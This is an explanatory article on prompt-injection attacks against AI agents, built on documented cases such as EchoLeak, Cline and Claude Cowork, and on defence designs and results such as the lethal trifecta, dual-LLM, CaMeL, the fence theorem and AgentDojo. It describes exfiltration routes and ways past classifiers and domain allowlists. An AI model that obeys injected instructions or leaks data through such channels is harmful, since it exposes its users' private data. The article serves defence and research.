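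In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. An attacker could have made Copilot leak confidential information by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft already had classifiers to catch such emails, but Aim's researchers got past them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything, and said nobody had been affected.

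Researchers found EchoLeak, but companies have used prompt injection to promote themselves. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The instructions were to remember the company as a trusted source, so that the visitor's assistant might recommend it later. This is closer to spam than to theft, but the visitor does not know why the assistant prefers that company.

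A more serious case that month involved Cline, a coding assistant whose developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports. A security researcher had publicly warned that outsiders could hijack the agent. Days later someone used publishing credentials, apparently stolen through the same weakness, to release an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before the developers withdrew it. OpenClaw is not malicious, but the intruder could have installed something that was.

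Criminals are also building tools for these attacks, as Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August.

The EchoLeak, summary-button and Cline cases do not provide a reliable figure for money lost. Losses are hard to count because a hijacked agent works through its owner's account. If it forwards a document, the log may show only that the owner's assistant forwarded it, and a victim who is later defrauded may never connect the fraud to the forwarding. A small number of known victims is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

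Companies have deployed agents anyway. In January 2026 Microsoft said it had sold 15 million paid subscriptions to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Anthropic opened its browser extension to every customer on its Max plan in November 2025, while writing that a 1% attack success rate was still a "meaningful risk".

### Is it a risk like fraud?

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which no one expects to eliminate. On this view, a company should reduce the risk, watch for attacks and accept some losses, as banks do with card fraud. OpenAI says its automated attacker helps it find and fix weaknesses before criminals use them. Microsoft's response to EchoLeak also supports this view, because a company that runs an assistant on its own servers can protect all its customers at once. An attacker who sends the same message to a million people is likely to be noticed and blocked, much as browser flaws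 tend to be fixed once attackers use them widely.

The comparison with fraud works best when the victim can see the damage and undo it. The owner of the vending machine can restore a price or refund a cancelled order, but nobody can take back a medical record or a company's source code once a stranger has read it. Banks also know fairly well how much they lose to fraud. The companies that sell agents publish how often attacks succeed in tests, but not how much their customers lose, so outsiders cannot judge whether an agent's benefits outweigh the losses.

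Retrying is also easier and less risky for an attacker than for an ordinary swindler. A swindler who telephones a hundred people must spend time on each, and any of them may report him, while someone attacking an agent can test thousands of messages on a copy and send only the best one. The vendor may be able to detect the testing, but the victim's employer sees only one email. GPT-Red used this method against the vending machine.

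Monitoring is therefore a better defence against mass attacks than against a patient attacker with one valuable target. A shop may reasonably let an agent handle orders that the shop can cancel, and accept the losses from a few hijackings. A law firm whose agent reads both confidential files and strangers' emails could expose a client's secrets in one attack, even if attacks rarely succeed.

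## Agent designs that limit what a hijacked model can do

Developers can also assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and build the rest of the agent so that a fooled model can do little harm. Chrome's designers took the same approach with its sandbox.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offered a simple rule for deciding what to let an agent do. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

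- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, however easily the model is tricked. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, but agents have many ways to send data. An agent that can't send email may still display an image from the attacker's server, and the web address it requests can contain stolen text.

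One tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that could read bug reports anyone could file, open private code and publish changes. Companies had quickly blocked nearly all the attacks Willison had collected against their own products. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers can create a dangerous combination that no single supplier can fix.

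People can sometimes split a job so that no stage has all three. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), by an engineer at the company Liberis, describes how to do this when repairing software. One session reads the private code and writes a list of questions. A separate session, with no access to the code, searches the web for answers. The model then uses the answers to repair the code, but a person has to read them first because they may include an attacker's instructions.

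The rule only prevents data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still follow instructions in a stranger's email to delete its owner's files.

Some ordinary jobs need all three abilities. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise her unread emails and answer the one from her dentist. The assistant has to read private mail, some of it from strangers, and send a message. In another of the emails, an attacker tells the assistant to send her tax documents to a stranger. To follow Willison's rule, the assistant could draft the reply to the dentist and leave her to send it. Several designs try to let the assistant send the reply itself.

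### Keeping strangers' text away from the tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models. The privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. On the inbox task, the design would work like this:

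1. The controller gives the woman's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the unread emails. The controller fetches them and stores them under a label, "emails". It tells the privileged model the label but doesn't show it the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of "emails" and a draft answer to the dentist. The quarantined model writes both, and the controller stores them as "summary" and "reply".
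4. The privileged model tells the controller to show the woman "summary" and send "reply" to the dentist. The controller fills in the text.

The attacker's email may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything. Willison allowed one exception to the separation, in which the quarantined model may pass back an answer from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

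Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and the protection fails if even one programming mistake shows the privileged model a stranger's text. If the quarantined model is hijacked, it could also write a summary that persuades the woman to paste her private data into the attacker's website.

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in the design. The privileged model may not have the dentist's address and may use the quarantined model to find it in the emails. The attacker's email can then supply a different address, so the assistant follows the correct steps but sends the reply to the attacker.

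A related approach is to have the model plan before it reads any emails. A model that has seen only the woman's request writes the complete list of steps: fetch the emails, summarise them, draft an answer and send it. An ordinary program then carries out the list, so nothing in an email can add a step that forwards her tax documents. The plan may include choices, such as replying only if the dentist asked a question, and an email can influence which option the program takes. But planning alone doesn't protect the values the steps use, so the attacker may still change the recipient or the text of the reply.

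### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a system that combines two models with a fixed plan and tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of policies.

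On the inbox task, a policy might let the assistant email only addresses the woman already trusts. If the quarantined model found the dentist's address in an email, the address would carry a tag marking it as untrusted content. The interpreter would compare it with her trusted addresses and ask her before sending to a new one. Another policy could stop the assistant from sending anything derived from her tax documents to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

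The quarantined model does an easier task than the planner, so it can be smaller and might run on the woman's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then never see her emails.

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. But Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved". Somebody has to write the policies and keep them current, and people who get too many approval requests stop reading them. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers were working, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

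The tags also depend on data being labeled correctly at the start. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems of this kind generally trust whatever the user types. A stranger's text therefore gets the user's authority when the user pastes it in. The deployed version of FIDES, a similar system, treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

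### CaMeL's results and cost

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions and 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same model without a defence. None of the injections that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so it would cost nearly three times as much to run.

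The loss was larger in a newer test. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave 112 professional tasks to groups of agents in which one agent coordinated four specialists. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. CaMeL worked reasonably well only after the researchers added a description of each tool's output format.

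Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages and one coordinated the others. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and CaMeL kept it away from the planners of the database agent and the coordinator. But the coordinator put a summary of the data into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

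To fix this, the researchers made agents send each other instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on something a tool returned. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent ran ordinary CaMeL, and never with the fix.

The test used fixed attacks, and they were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The researchers also switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the results show whether an attacker could add new actions but not whether the tags would have caught a false address.

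### Dongol's machine-checked proofs

A benchmark can't show that every possible attack will fail. In November 2026 Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey published *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, with proofs that cover every attack within a stated threat model. The paper describes agents that follow a plan made before they read anything untrusted. A monitor that the attacker can't control allows or refuses each tool call. Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude models, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified them.

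Proving that an agent is secure requires a definition of a leak. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content. A strict definition, under which nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's private data, would rule out a calendar assistant whose job is to tell people when its owner is free.

If an attacker sends the same emails to two copies of an agent whose users have different secrets, and gets different messages back, the attacker can tell the two secrets apart. Dongol calls an agent "relatively secure" if, whenever an injection lets an attacker tell two secrets apart, some input would have made the reference agent reveal the difference too.

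Two of Dongol's examples show how this works:

- Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker's email doesn't ask for a meeting but tells the agent to send the calendar, and it does. Dongol's definition accepts this, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting.
- The agent also has access to a private reset code. An injection makes it include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent reveal the code, so this is a leak.

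The definition can be too lenient. For example, suppose an agent lets anyone guess a secret number and reports whether the guess is right, and an injection makes it send the number. Even without the injection, an attacker could tell any two numbers apart by guessing one of them, so the agent still counts as relatively secure, although the injection saves the attacker many guesses. Dongol also gives a stricter definition, which this agent does not meet.

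### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that takes away every tool an injection could use, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol proved that any plan is relatively secure if the monitor has such a fence and never gives those tools back. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the first untrusted read, the model hasn't seen any of the attacker's instructions, so it behaves like the reference agent's model.
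2. After that, the monitor refuses every tool call that an injection asks for, and the attacker can't see the refusals.
3. The monitor treats the steps in the plan the same way for both agents.
4. The attacker therefore sees only what the reference agent could also have shown.

The theorem assumes that each injection contains instructions for a single tool call and that no secret affects when the model obeys.

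A restriction on the agent must take effect before the attacker's text reaches the model. Suppose the agent reads an email from the attacker, looks up a secret and only then gives up its ability to send messages. The model could follow the email's instructions and send the secret before the restriction takes effect. If the agent gives up that ability after reading the email but before the lookup, the secret is protected, but the model could still send private data already in its memory before the restriction begins.

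Dongol took the idea of relative security from research on the Spectre processor flaw. Programmers can put a barrier just before the code that would leak a secret through Spectre. For an agent, a barrier at that point is too late, because the injected text includes the tool call that leaks the secret, and the model may make that call at any time after reading the text.

A fence would let the woman's assistant summarise her inbox but not answer the dentist, because the assistant would lose the ability to send email when it opened the first message. She could approve the reply instead, but she would have to approve its exact text. If she approved one use of the email tool without specifying the text, an injection could use that approval to send a secret, and the monitor would then refuse her real reply. If she approved the exact text, an injection could at most use the email tool to send that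 reply early, though an attacker who timed the messages might still learn a little.

Dongol also analysed 25 small example agents. Ten were relatively secure, though some only against the attacks he modelled. Nine leaked, and the results for the other six depended on further assumptions, such as whether the attacker could see refused requests. One agent with tags like CaMeL's was secure whatever the quarantined model did, but the monitor also blocked the honest reply. Another leaked even though every message passed the tag check. Its plan sent a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, so an injection could use that choice to reveal something about the user's notes. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this, but Dongol did not analyse it.

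The proofs cover leaks but not other harm, such as deleting a mailbox or paying a false invoice. They also don't cover groups of agents, tools whose answers an attacker can choose after seeing the request, or side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through the size of encrypted messages. A monitor that refuses everything would satisfy the proofs, so developers have to check separately that the agent still does its job. Most importantly, the proofs apply only to agents with a fixed plan, not to the usual agent, whose model reads each result and then chooses the next action.

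### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of work that a fixed plan handles badly. A programmer asks an agent to summarise a bug report. The agent opens the report, finds that the problem depends on another one and decides to summarise both. The text it read has changed its task, as an injection would, but here the change is useful. People use agents largely to avoid spelling out every step, so most buyers probably want an agent that can adjust its plan in this way.

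Setting permissions for such an agent is also hard. If someone asks it to comment on one bug report, it needs access to that report's comment box and nothing else. If the next request is to summarise the report, the agent needs different permissions, but by then it may have read an attacker's text. Clearing its memory would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured what these designs lose on such work. They wrote 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each required the agent to change its plan after reading something, and some of what it read contained helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, which helps explain why CaMeL lost so little there.

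Li and colleagues also tested Progent, which checks every tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates, and DRIFT, which makes a plan but can approve some departures from it. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
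| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

The defences did stop most attacks. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, DRIFT cut it to 0.8% and CaMeL cut it to zero. But CaMeL's result means little here, because the agent completed no tasks under CaMeL.

The test was also unusually hard for agents with fixed plans. Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which such plans fail and told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. In practice, an agent could stop and ask its user to approve a new plan. Nobody knows what share of real work needs replanning, so the loss in an ordinary office could be much smaller than in this test or much larger than on AgentDojo.

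In a 2025 paper quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Debenedetti and several other researchers concluded that general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while the agents and their defences relied on current language models. They advised developers to build agents for narrower jobs instead.

### Attackers who know the design

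Most tests of these designs use attacks that the researchers chose in advance, a method that Nasr and colleagues showed to be unreliable. Restricted designs should be harder to beat, because an attacker who fools the model must still find something harmful that the rules allow.

In 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of Progent on AgentDojo with a weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to get round Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, so knowing about the defence didn't help the attacker. This evidence is encouraging but weak. The researchers used only one handwritten attack template, and they say that a stronger attack, optimised by computer against the model, remains untested.

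Dongol's fence theorem covers attackers who know about the fence, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. Such an attacker would look for places where the real software breaks those assumptions. For example, the assistant might load an image while showing the woman her summary, and loading it would send a message that the monitor never checked.

### What companies have shipped

Some companies now restrict how data can leave their agents. Willison writes that the tool for opening web pages in Claude's chat product could visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This stopped attackers from making Claude visit a new address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that an attacker could use a series of such links on a hostile website to obtain a user's name, home city and employer.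 Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following those links.

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could by default contact only approved internet domains. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor noticed that these included Anthropic's own file storage service. An injection could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service without violating the restriction.

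Auto mode, which became the default for most users of Anthropic's coding agent in August 2026, relies on classifiers instead of fixed limits. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against it. Willison said he would like to see more independent confirmation.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits the network requests that ChatGPT could use to send private data to an attacker. It doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading injected instructions, which could still make an answer wrong. Willison praised it because fixed rules enforce the limits, rather than another model. He also took its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said users lose some features in Lockdown Mode and that it is "not meant for everyone", but is worthwhile for people at higher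 risk.
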